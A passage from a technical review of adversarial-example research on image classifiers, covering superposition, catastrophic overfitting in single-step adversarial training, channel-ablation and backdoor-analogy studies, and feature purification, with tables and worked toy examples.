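$W_e$ holds the weights into the hidden layer, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions along which the network reads the target and source classes. The formula changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's hidden-layer direction and $w_t - w_s$. In the four-feature example, an attack from class 1 to class 2 has $w_t - w_s = (-1, 1)$. The best perturbation lowers features 1 and 4 and raises features 2 and 3, all by the same amount, so half of the budget goes to features 3 and 4, which belong to unrelated classes.

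The researchers then compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. An independent replication in 2026 repeated the comparison and added a stricter baseline, random perturbations that also fooled the network:

| Classes | Hidden units | PGD and prediction, original study | PGD and prediction, replication | Successful random perturbations, replication |
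|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replication probably reached higher values because it kept optimizing the perturbation with PGD after the prediction had changed. The last column shows that any successful perturbation has to point partly in the predicted direction, so comparing PGD only with arbitrary random directions, which score about 0, overstates the match.

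A linear network should produce a close match with or without superposition, because the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly the vector in the formula and is the same for every input. The replication found equally close matches when the network had as many hidden units as classes, although attacks on that network rarely succeeded.

Better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network one hidden unit per class, none of their 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In the replication, which used a stronger version of PGD, robust accuracy was 97.3% with five classes and five hidden units. With two hidden units, robust accuracy fell from 100% for two classes to 50.4% for six and 18.7% for eight. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others. Attacks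 between the remaining classes then did not perturb that class's inputs.

They also studied what determines the arrangement of the directions. They trained networks with seven classes and two hidden units from different random starting weights, varied which inputs tended to be active together, and measured how often an attack on one network also fooled another:

| Inputs that tend to be active together | Attacks that transfer |
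|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Those of paired classes | 33% |
| Those of neighbouring classes in a fixed circle | 98% |

Each network arranged the classes in its own order when the inputs were unrelated, but with the circular pattern, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. A rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, so a perturbation that works on one network also works on the others.

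The replication found the same trend in transfer but a different effect of correlations on how features are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues argue that features which are often active together move to right angles to avoid interference. In the replication, paired features did this only when the hidden layer had spare capacity. When capacity was limited, they moved towards each other until they shared a direction.

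These results suggest that Nakkiran's "bugs", the attacks that fool one network but not others trained on the same data, might exploit overlaps specific to one network's weights. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it on his perturbations.

### From synthetic networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same structure in vision transformers that classify photographs. They inserted a narrow layer just before the classification layer, so the network had to distinguish up to 100 or 200 classes using fewer dimensions than classes. For each successful attack, they recorded how much the perturbation changed each class's score. They compared these changes with the overlap between each class's direction and $w_t - w_s$, leaving out the original and target classes because the attack itself determines their changes.

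On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In one CIFAR-10 attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

The highest values are partly due to the set-up. With two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so raising one score and lowering another largely determines the other eight. The transformer with two dimensions also classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten.

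However, the effect can appear without an artificial bottleneck. In CIFAR-10 transformers, training with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective dimensions of the networks' activity from 29 to about 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Some standard classifiers also have few dimensions for their task. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions.

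The bottleneck does intervene on superposition in an image classifier, but the main results concern the structure of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. They don't show that superposition made the transformers more vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They also measured only the class directions in the last layer, so their results don't show how earlier layers store robust and non-robust features.

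### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

Gorton and Lewis make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each is active less often, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability affected each other in these toy networks.

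*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of network but set in advance which features were robust, multiplying 30 features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. When features were active 10% or 12% of the time, ordinary training stored all 100 features in the 20 hidden units, so the two kinds had to share units. Adversarial training dropped all 70 non-robust features and kept the 30 robust ones.

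This is the most direct demonstration of sharing, but the task is very different from image classification. The network only reconstructs its input, so a "non-robust" feature here is a weak one, not one that predicts a class. When features are active 10% of the time, the attack's budget is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have. Dropping a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. A non-robust feature in a real classifier can matter much more to the network's performance.

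Nobody knows all the features of a real network in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 models for ImageNet. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the adversarially trained models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but adversarial training may make a layer's activity easier to reconstruct for other reasons. They acknowledge that they couldn't test whether superposition causes vulnerability in real models, because they have no way to change it directly.

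Their autoencoders also gave the average number of active features for 100,000 images of each kind:

| Layer group | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump from 126 to 351 is consistent with PGD working by slightly activating many interfering features. But Gorton and Lewis compared attacked images only with clean ones, not with images with random noise of the same size. An autoencoder may also need more dictionary entries to describe any activity unlike its training data. The count therefore shows a difference in activity, like the path measurements in ordinary networks, but doesn't establish that the extra features caused the errors.

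Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the predicted effect of adversarial training with a different measure. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features $F$. Dividing this by the number of neurons $N$ gives the degree of superposition:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

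If four features have equal shares of the activation, $F = 4$, so in a layer of two neurons $\psi$ is 2. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6 and $\psi$ about 1.3.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes of digits or clothing, adversarial training up to doubled the effective number of features. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times more.

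The two studies of ResNet-18 don't necessarily contradict each other. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training removes features when a task is hard for the size of the network, and Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But the results count against a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. Similarly, Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

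In the account of Stevinson and colleagues, a feature is robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and non-robust if it overlaps with them. They infer that the same pattern in an image could be a robust feature in one network and a non-robust feature in another. If so, it would make little sense to look for the neurons that carry non-robust features, because the fragility would lie in the overlap between features.

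### How stable are the extracted features?

Comparisons of features between clean and attacked inputs assume that the extraction tool gives stable results. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this assumption on language models. They replaced one word with a synonym, or had another model rephrase the whole sentence, and compared the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after. The table shows the average Jaccard index across layers:

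| Language model | One synonym | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Two sets of 20 features share about 11 features when the index is 0.37 and about 5 when it is 0.13. In one example, slightly paraphrasing a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed its leading features to ones about workplace culture.

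Some of this instability comes from the language models themselves. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-synonym cases, so its internal activity may really have changed. Ladner and Althoff also retrained an autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer to follow the model more closely under such changes. This reduced the guaranteed limit on the autoencoder's error by about 90%, but they still could not prove that more than two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place.

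The results also depend on the tool. A transcoder, which imitates the output of part of a layer instead of reconstructing the layer's activity, scored 0.79 on GPT-2 with one synonym, while the autoencoder scored 0.37. In Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder was more stable than the transcoder.

Swapping words is a larger change than an invisible perturbation of an image, and Ladner and Althoff didn't test image classifiers. But Gorton and Lewis relied on the same kind of autoencoder, as did Bereska and colleagues. A difference between the features of clean and attacked images would be more convincing if researchers also measured how much the features change under harmless alterations of the same size, and switched off the features that differ to see whether the attack stopped working.

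## Can single-step adversarial training create a separate route?

Single-step adversarial training can create something close to a separate route, but only for one narrow kind of attacked image. When this training fails through catastrophic overfitting, some networks learn to recognise their own FGSM perturbations. In one experiment, that ability depended almost entirely on a single channel, and removing the channel barely changed accuracy on clean images. Nobody has reported a removal that lowers accuracy on clean images but not on FGSM images. Other networks with the same failure show weaker signs of separate routes.

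### A sudden collapse

Single-step training takes little extra compute because it needs only one extra gradient per batch of images, while PGD needs one for every step. The network usually becomes more robust for several epochs (passes through the training data). Then its accuracy against PGD can drop to almost zero while its accuracy against FGSM rises.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Much of the change happened between two of these snapshots:

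| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity of the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

After the collapse, the single step no longer points towards the adversarial examples that PGD finds. The collapse does not show up in the training loss because the loss covers only FGSM images, which the network classifies well.

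*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the failure as overfitting to a weak attack, not to the training images. The paper found the same failure with a one-step version of DeepFool, so FGSM isn't the only cause.

### A label hidden in the perturbation

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, describe an effect they call self-fitting. An FGSM perturbation depends on the image, the weights and the label, and the label is also what the network is trained to predict. If the weights make each label produce a recognisable perturbation, the network can identify the label from the perturbation and ignore the image.

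It may seem odd that an attack on the correct label could help the network find it. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network predicts class +1 if its score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The score is $d + g(z)$, where $d$ is the evidence from the picture and $z$ measures a faint pattern. The pattern is absent from clean images ($z = 0$), and the budget lets an attacker move $z$ anywhere between −1 and 1. Let

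$$g(z) = z - 2z^3$$

At $z = 0$, the curve slopes upwards. To attack an image with the label +1, FGSM therefore lowers $z$, and it takes the full step to −1. But the curve has turned by then, and $g(-1) = +1$, so the attack raises the score. With the label −1, FGSM moves $z$ to +1, where $g = -1$. Either way, the full step reveals the label. For a picture of class +1 with $d = 0.2$, the results are:

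| Change to the image | $z$ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | +1 |
| Full FGSM step, correct label | −1 | 1.20 | +1 |
| Half an FGSM step, correct label | −0.5 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Full FGSM step, wrong label | 1 | −0.80 | −1 |

PGD with small steps settles near $z = -0.41$, the lowest point of the dip, where the toy network misclassifies the image. The network still resists FGSM and classifies the clean image correctly.

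The second row describes an attack that lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse.

The last row of the table corresponds to the main test by He and colleagues. They gave each image a random label, created the FGSM perturbation for that label and counted how often the network predicted that label. With ten classes, a network that ignored the perturbation would predict the random label about 10% of the time. A normal network should predict it even less often because FGSM pushes the prediction away from the label.

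The researchers trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The collapse came at epoch 23 with a budget of 8/255 and at epoch 10 with 16/255. Accuracy on the random labels then rose as training continued, to about 40% at 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255. They suggest that a larger perturbation carries more information about the label. They also gradually increased the FGSM step on one test image. Small steps made the network less confident in the label used to generate the perturbation, while steps close to the full budget made it more confident, as in the toy example.

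The perturbation therefore nearly always overrode the photograph at 16/255, but did so much less often at 8/255. About a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so a score of 40% means the network predicted perhaps a third of the wrong ones.

### Do all collapsed networks read the label?

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, found that perturbations after the collapse point in "meaningless directions". Pan considers the collapse a case of gradient masking, which doesn't require a second route. In this account, the training attack stops having any effect, so the network in practice trains on clean images.

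The random-label result shows that the perturbations carry some information, at least in the networks He and colleagues tested. But the two descriptions may be compatible, because a perturbation can reveal the label even if it is unrelated to the features of the data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how well the perturbations matched those features, not whether the network could recover the label from the perturbations.

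Accuracy figures suggest that the strength of self-fitting varies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet18 networks with two variants of FGSM and a budget of 16/255. One variant starts from random noise, and the other starts from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs. The table compares their collapsed networks with that of He and colleagues:

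| Network | Clean images | Images at the attack's starting point | FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.9% | Same as clean | 99.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, random start, CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, earlier perturbations, CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 88.3% | 80.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, random start, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 52.4% | 47.4% |

In the first row, the perturbation clearly raises accuracy. In the other three, accuracy is lower after the FGSM step than before it, so these averages give no evidence that the network infers the label from the perturbation. It may still do so for some images, and a random-label test could show how many.

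He et al. also turned off weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to make the collapse easier to reproduce. This may have made the self-fitting unusually strong.

### Removing one channel

To find where the network recognises the perturbation, He and colleagues recorded the outputs of the first layer's 64 channels for all FGSM training images and calculated each channel's variance. After the collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, while many hardly responded at all. The researchers call this channel differentiation. They then removed the channel with the highest variance. The numbers in brackets are the changes in percentage points:

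| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no collapse | 75.2% (−0.4) | 50.0% (−2.6) | 41.5% (+0.4) |
| ResNet18, collapsed | 75.9% (±0.4) | 99.3% (−86.3) | 0.1% (±2.2) |
| WideResNet28-10, no collapse | 76.4% (−19.9) | 51.2% (−19.5) | 45.4% (−16.2) |
| WideResNet28-10, collapsed | 79.2% (−10.4) | 99.5% (−92.4) | 0.0% (+0.1) |

The ± marks two changes whose direction is uncertain. According to the paper's text, clean accuracy in the collapsed ResNet18 rose from 75.9% to 76.3%, but its table lists a 0.4-point drop. The table also lists a 2.2-point drop in PGD accuracy, which is impossible because that accuracy started at 0.1%. The text is therefore probably right about the clean images, and either way, the change is tiny compared with the drop in FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0%.

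This result is stronger than most findings of selective damage because the FGSM images were the easier ones for this network, yet its accuracy on them fell far more. The network that did not collapse is a useful control, since removing its highest-variance channel lowered its FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

With the channel removed, accuracy on FGSM images is 13.0%, far below the network's accuracy on clean images. If the other channels processed FGSM images as they process clean ones, accuracy should have stayed near 76%. The perturbation probably still misleads the rest of the network, and the removed channel had been supplying enough evidence for the correct label to outweigh this effect. If so, FGSM images pass through both the special channel and the ordinary ones.

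The WideResNet result is less clear-cut because removing the channel also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. WideResNet's first layer has only 16 channels, so each one matters more, and the network without a collapse lost almost 20 points. Removing the channel still reduced FGSM accuracy far more than clean accuracy, but the channel evidently helped classify clean images too.

These results show only a single dissociation, since no removal took away clean accuracy while sparing accuracy on the perturbations. A network may need only one channel to detect a simple pattern and many to recognise a photograph. Losing that channel would then hurt the simple task far more, even if both tasks shared everything after the first layer. A stricter test would remove the channels that matter most for clean images and check whether the network can still recover random labels from FGSM perturbations.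 He and colleagues also report no comparison with removing a randomly chosen channel.

When training continued after the removed channel's weights were set to zero, the network soon regained accuracy against PGD, but it collapsed again some epochs later. The channel therefore helps sustain the failure, but training can rebuild the same ability elsewhere.

### Activation differences and large weights

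A channel may vary a lot between clean photographs, so variance isn't necessarily the best guide to which channels respond to an attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead compared each channel's activations on clean and attacked versions of the same image. They measured the differences at five points in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. At the first three points, the differences stayed small during stable training and jumped when the network collapsed.

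The researchers converted the average squared difference $V$ of each channel into a score between 0 and 1:

$$T = \tanh(100\,V)$$

A channel with $V = 0.001$ gets a score of 0.10, while one with $V = 0.03$ gets 0.995. At the first measuring point of the collapsed network, most channels had low scores and a few had very high ones. The same channels had high scores for different attacked images.

Switching off the channels with scores above 0.99 made the network much more accurate on attacked images and slightly changed its clean accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 continued the trend, but lowering it to 0.1 sharply reduced clean accuracy. When the researchers instead used He and colleagues' variance criterion to choose the same number of channels to switch off, accuracy was lower on both clean and attacked images.

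Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack adds strong signals in a few channels but leaves most evidence from the picture intact, which they call "feature coverage" as opposed to feature destruction. Their result is compatible with that of He and colleagues, whose network became worse on FGSM images after losing a channel, because Zhao and colleagues' 2024 test included PGD images. A collapsed network gets PGD images wrong, so removing the channels that carry the error can help.

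Part of the gain may come from disrupting the perturbations, which the researchers made for the intact network. They found that adding random noise to the input also restored accuracy on attacked images. The comparison with variance-based removal suggests that the choice of channels matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this disruption alone.

Despite these selective effects, Zhao and colleagues write that channels can't be divided directly into data and adversarial branches, because every removal affected clean accuracy. Their measurements are more consistent with a few channels contributing unequally to the processing of clean and adversarial inputs than with two separate routes.

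Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for the shortcut in individual weights. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. During the collapse, the early layers changed first and most. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies certain patterns, nearly tripled. The researchers then removed weights from the collapsed network:

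- **Random weights in layers 1 to 5:** FGSM accuracy fell from 26% to 6% as they removed more weights, while PGD accuracy rose slightly.
- **The smallest weights in the same layers:** Neither accuracy changed much.
- **The largest 10% of weights in the same layers:** FGSM accuracy fell by 22%, presumably meaning percentage points, and PGD accuracy rose to 2.65%.
- **The largest weights in layers 14 to 17:** The effect was weaker.

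Lin and colleagues call the mechanism a pseudo-robust shortcut because it protects the network against FGSM but not against stronger attacks. Their results agree with He and colleagues' findings about the early layers but are weaker evidence for a separate route. The experiment compares only FGSM and PGD and doesn't report clean accuracy after the removals, so the large weights might be just as important for clean images. The recovery to 2.65% is also small. The paper describes the shortcut as an almost perfect defence against FGSM, but the network's FGSM accuracy was only 26% before the removals.

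### The comparison with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by adding a small trigger, such as a coloured square, to some of the training images. The network then classifies normal images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that FGSM perturbations become such triggers during catastrophic overfitting, without anyone planting them.

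Their evidence for two pathways comes from the perturbations. In a stable network, perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions. In the collapsed one, the distributions overlapped completely. Zhao and colleagues infer that an adversarial pathway now dominates the gradient and write the weights as two sets:

$$\theta = \{\theta_{\text{adv}}, \theta_{\text{data}}\}$$

They don't identify which weights belong to each set or switch either set off. A single set of weights with a sharply curved loss could also produce such perturbations.

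The overlap also seems to conflict with the idea that perturbations reveal the class. The researchers explain this by proposing that each perturbation contains a weak trigger shared by its class, mixed with much stronger patterns unrelated to the class. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushed new perturbations away from it. This prevented the collapse. With random starts on CIFAR-10, final accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 0% to 21.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%.

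That result is consistent with class triggers but doesn't prove they exist, since many other penalties also prevent the collapse. Class triggers fit less well with the finding that perturbations within a class were less similar in FGSM training than in PGD training, since a shared trigger should make them more similar. However, the network's predictions for these perturbations were more uniform, which would fit a network that responds to a weak component they share.

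Zhao and colleagues also borrowed methods for removing backdoors. They trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch and then returned to FGSM training. All three runs with random starts stayed stable when they updated all layers, but collapsed again when they updated only the first few. They caution that such repairs are often temporary. If a short period of clean training can remove the shortcut, the network probably needs continued FGSM training to maintain it.

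The collapsed networks contained some weights that were unusually large compared with the average for their layer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these weights form most of the adversarial pathway, which would agree with the results of Lin and colleagues' removal experiments. But Zhao and colleagues tested this only by penalising large weights during training, not by removing them from a trained network and comparing its clean and FGSM accuracy.

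### Why training takes the shortcut

Robust features are harder to learn than non-robust ones, so a network has something to gain if the training attack stops working. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by adding an easy feature to every CIFAR-10 image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here $v(y)$ is a pattern that depends only on the class, and $\beta$ is the largest change it makes to a pixel. With budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse. With the added pattern, the result depended on its strength:

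| Strength of the pattern | Result of FGSM training |
|---|---|
| Much weaker than the budget | The network ignores the pattern and trains normally |
| About equal to the budget | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Much stronger than the budget | The network relies on the pattern and is robust |

In the middle case, the pattern is useful but not robust enough on its own. When tested on images with the wrong class's pattern, a PGD-trained network used both the original picture and the pattern. An FGSM-trained network did the same until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied only on the pattern, like a network without adversarial training.

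They explain the collapse through curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. The network has to increase the curvature of its loss surface to combine the two kinds of features. PGD training limits this increase, but FGSM follows only the slope at its starting point, so the network can evade the attack by increasing the curvature further, as in the toy example. The FGSM-trained network's final curvature was 100 times that of the PGD-trained network.

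Two further interventions support the view that the data play a role in collapse. When the researchers removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the added patterns, curvature stayed low and no network collapsed. At a budget of 8/255, removing fine detail from the ordinary CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% for PGD training on the same images. At 16/255, robust accuracy after FGSM training stayed at 0%.

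This account explains why the network benefits from disabling FGSM, while self-fitting describes one way it might do so. The two accounts differ on what the network uses afterwards. In the experiments with added patterns, it returned to non-robust features of the data, which are present in both clean and attacked images, but in He and colleagues' experiments it relied heavily on the perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that, after the collapse, the network had almost completely forgotten the features that help with several classes at once.

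Pan questions whether the shortcut lowers the training loss much. Pan moved in small steps between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights, which stayed robust. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, yet PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. On this view, the weights drift into the collapse because the training loss doesn't penalize the change. Pan studied only the period around the collapse, whereas He and colleagues saw random-label accuracy keep rising afterwards. Drift could therefore start the failure, and self-fitting could develop later.

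### Keeping the slope consistent

The toy network can hide a label in $z$ only because its slope changes direction within the budget. At $z = 0$ the slope is +1, but at about 59% of the points between −1 and 1 it is negative. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a penalty called GradAlign that discourages this. It compares the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

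$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)$$

The random perturbation $\eta$ stays within the budget. The penalty is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. If the slope of $g$ kept the same sign throughout the budget, a full FGSM step would always push the score away from the label, and the perturbation could no longer help the network.

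He and colleagues found that aligning the clean image's gradient with that of its FGSM version, instead of the random copy, did not prevent the collapse. They think the network can use the label information in the FGSM image to satisfy the penalty. The loss can also have the same slope at both ends of the FGSM step and still bend in between, and checking at random points is more likely to detect this.

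GradAlign's results at large budgets are mixed. Lin and colleagues found that it kept 19.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, but in Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiments, all three GradAlign runs at that budget collapsed. Differences in training length or penalty strength might explain this. GradAlign is also slow, taking 36.1 seconds per epoch compared with 11.0 for plain FGSM training.

### Disturbing the weights

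Lin and colleagues prevent the collapse by changing the weights during training. At each step, their method, Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), does the following:

1. Calculate the FGSM perturbation with the current weights.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Calculate the training loss on the FGSM images with the shifted weights, and update from there.

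A label hidden in the perturbation depends on a close match between the weights that produce it and the weights that read it. LAP breaks this match because the two sets of weights differ. The shift is largest in the early layers, where Lin and colleagues located the shortcut. Its size in layer $l$ of $L$ is

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1 - \left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall strength. In a network of 17 layers, the fifth layer gets about 16% of the first layer's shift, and the last gets less than 1%.

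An older method that also shifts weights, but doesn't let the shifts accumulate, collapsed to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. Random shifts prevented the collapse but gave lower accuracy than LAP (11.2% compared with 15.7%). This suggests that whether the disturbance lasts matters more than its exact direction.

Random noise in the images can also help. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, add stronger noise before the FGSM step and don't clip the result back to the budget. They presented this as a way to avoid catastrophic overfitting, but Lin and colleagues later found that it failed at a budget of 32/255. Their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack were:

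| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same with LAP | 43.1% | 26.0% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 44.2% | 30.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 44.8% | 29.9% | 19.1% | 6.7% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.4% | 33.1% | 22.0% | 10.9% |

Better starting points aren't enough by themselves to prevent collapse. When He and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD before each FGSM step, the network still collapsed at a perturbation size of 16/255.

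Zhao and colleagues (2024) intervened most directly on the suspected route. They penalised activation differences between attacked images and copies with only the starting perturbation. This prevented the collapse when they applied the penalty at the second of their five measuring points, but not at the other four. They also caused a collapse in otherwise stable training at 8/255 by enlarging the differences in a few selected channels. Large activation differences can therefore help cause the collapse, but the penalty affects all later learning, so it doesn't isolate a pathway.

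Pan resets the weights to their running average only when accuracy against PGD drops on a set of validation images. Combined with a training method that keeps the average robust, this prevented the collapse in every run. It did not work with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

### Large steps in multi-step training

Adversarial training with several steps can also collapse. He et al. trained ResNet18 networks with PGD at a budget of 16/255 and varied the number and size of the steps. When each step was 12/255 or larger, the networks collapsed even with more steps. With the number of steps fixed, increasing the step size first raised robust accuracy, because the attacks became stronger, and then lowered it.

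The toy network shows how large steps can miss the adversarial examples. If each step is three quarters of the budget and the label is +1, PGD moves $z$ from 0 to −0.75, where the slope has reversed, so the next step takes it back to 0. The scores at these two points are 0.29 and 0.20, both correct, and the attack keeps stepping over the dip between them. With steps of a quarter of the budget, PGD moves $z$ to −0.25 and then −0.5, where the scores are −0.02 and −0.05. Both points are misclassified, so training has to remove the dip.

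## Does multi-step adversarial training repair shared features?

Multi-step adversarial training probably makes a network robust mainly by changing features it also uses for clean images, rather than by building a separate pathway for attacked images. According to one theory, the training cleans up existing features, and measurements inside robust networks partly support this. But some robust networks gain features or learn very different ones, so cleanup can't be the whole explanation. None of these measurements rules out a small group of components that mainly processes attacked images.

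### A small mixture in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that ordinary training gives each neuron one true feature plus a faint mixture of all the others. An attack adds up these mixtures, and adversarial training removes them. They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network under several assumptions:

- Each input is a sum of a few features plus noise, $x = Mz + \xi$. The columns of $M$ are the directions of $d$ possible features, all at right angles to each other, and $z$ holds their strengths.
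- Only about $k$ features are active in any input, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.
- The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, in which all the weights $w^\star_j$ have a similar size.
- Each neuron ignores sums below a threshold, which the researchers raise on a fixed schedule during training.

After ordinary training, many neurons have weights of the form

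$$w_i \approx \alpha\left(M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}\right)$$

Here $M_j$ is the neuron's true feature, $\alpha$ is a scale factor, and $\Theta(k/d)$ means a constant multiple of $k/d$. The sum is the "dense mixture".

Suppose there are 10,000 possible features, and an image contains 50 of them, each with a strength of +0.14 or −0.14, so the image vector has a length of about 1. The network has one neuron per feature, with a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.005 on each of the others. A neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is between −0.07 and 0.07. On a clean image, the positive and negative contributions from other features mostly cancel, adding only about 0.005 to a neuron's sum. The network's total score is typically about 0.5 in size.

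Now an attacker lowers all 10,000 features by 0.001 each, a perturbation of length 0.1. A neuron's own feature changes by only 0.001, but its mixture changes by 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.001, or 0.05. All 50 active neurons shift in the same direction, so the score falls by about 2.5 and a positive prediction becomes negative. Without the mixtures, the score would fall by only 0.05.

The mixtures come from gradient descent. Each step adds a little of whatever correlates with the label, and a weighted sum of all the features always correlates with it. Clean images barely activate the mixtures, so ordinary training doesn't remove them. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, they would build up even if every neuron started with a pure feature. Superposition isn't the cause, because the network in the proof has more neurons than features.

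In this model, the clean signal and the attack pass through the same neurons, so switching off a neuron removes both its true feature and its mixture. But the signal and the attack differ in direction. If the mixtures had exactly the form above, they would all lie close to one direction in the input, and removing that direction would have almost no effect on any single feature. Ablating directions might therefore show a separation that ablating neurons would not.

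### Removing the mixtures

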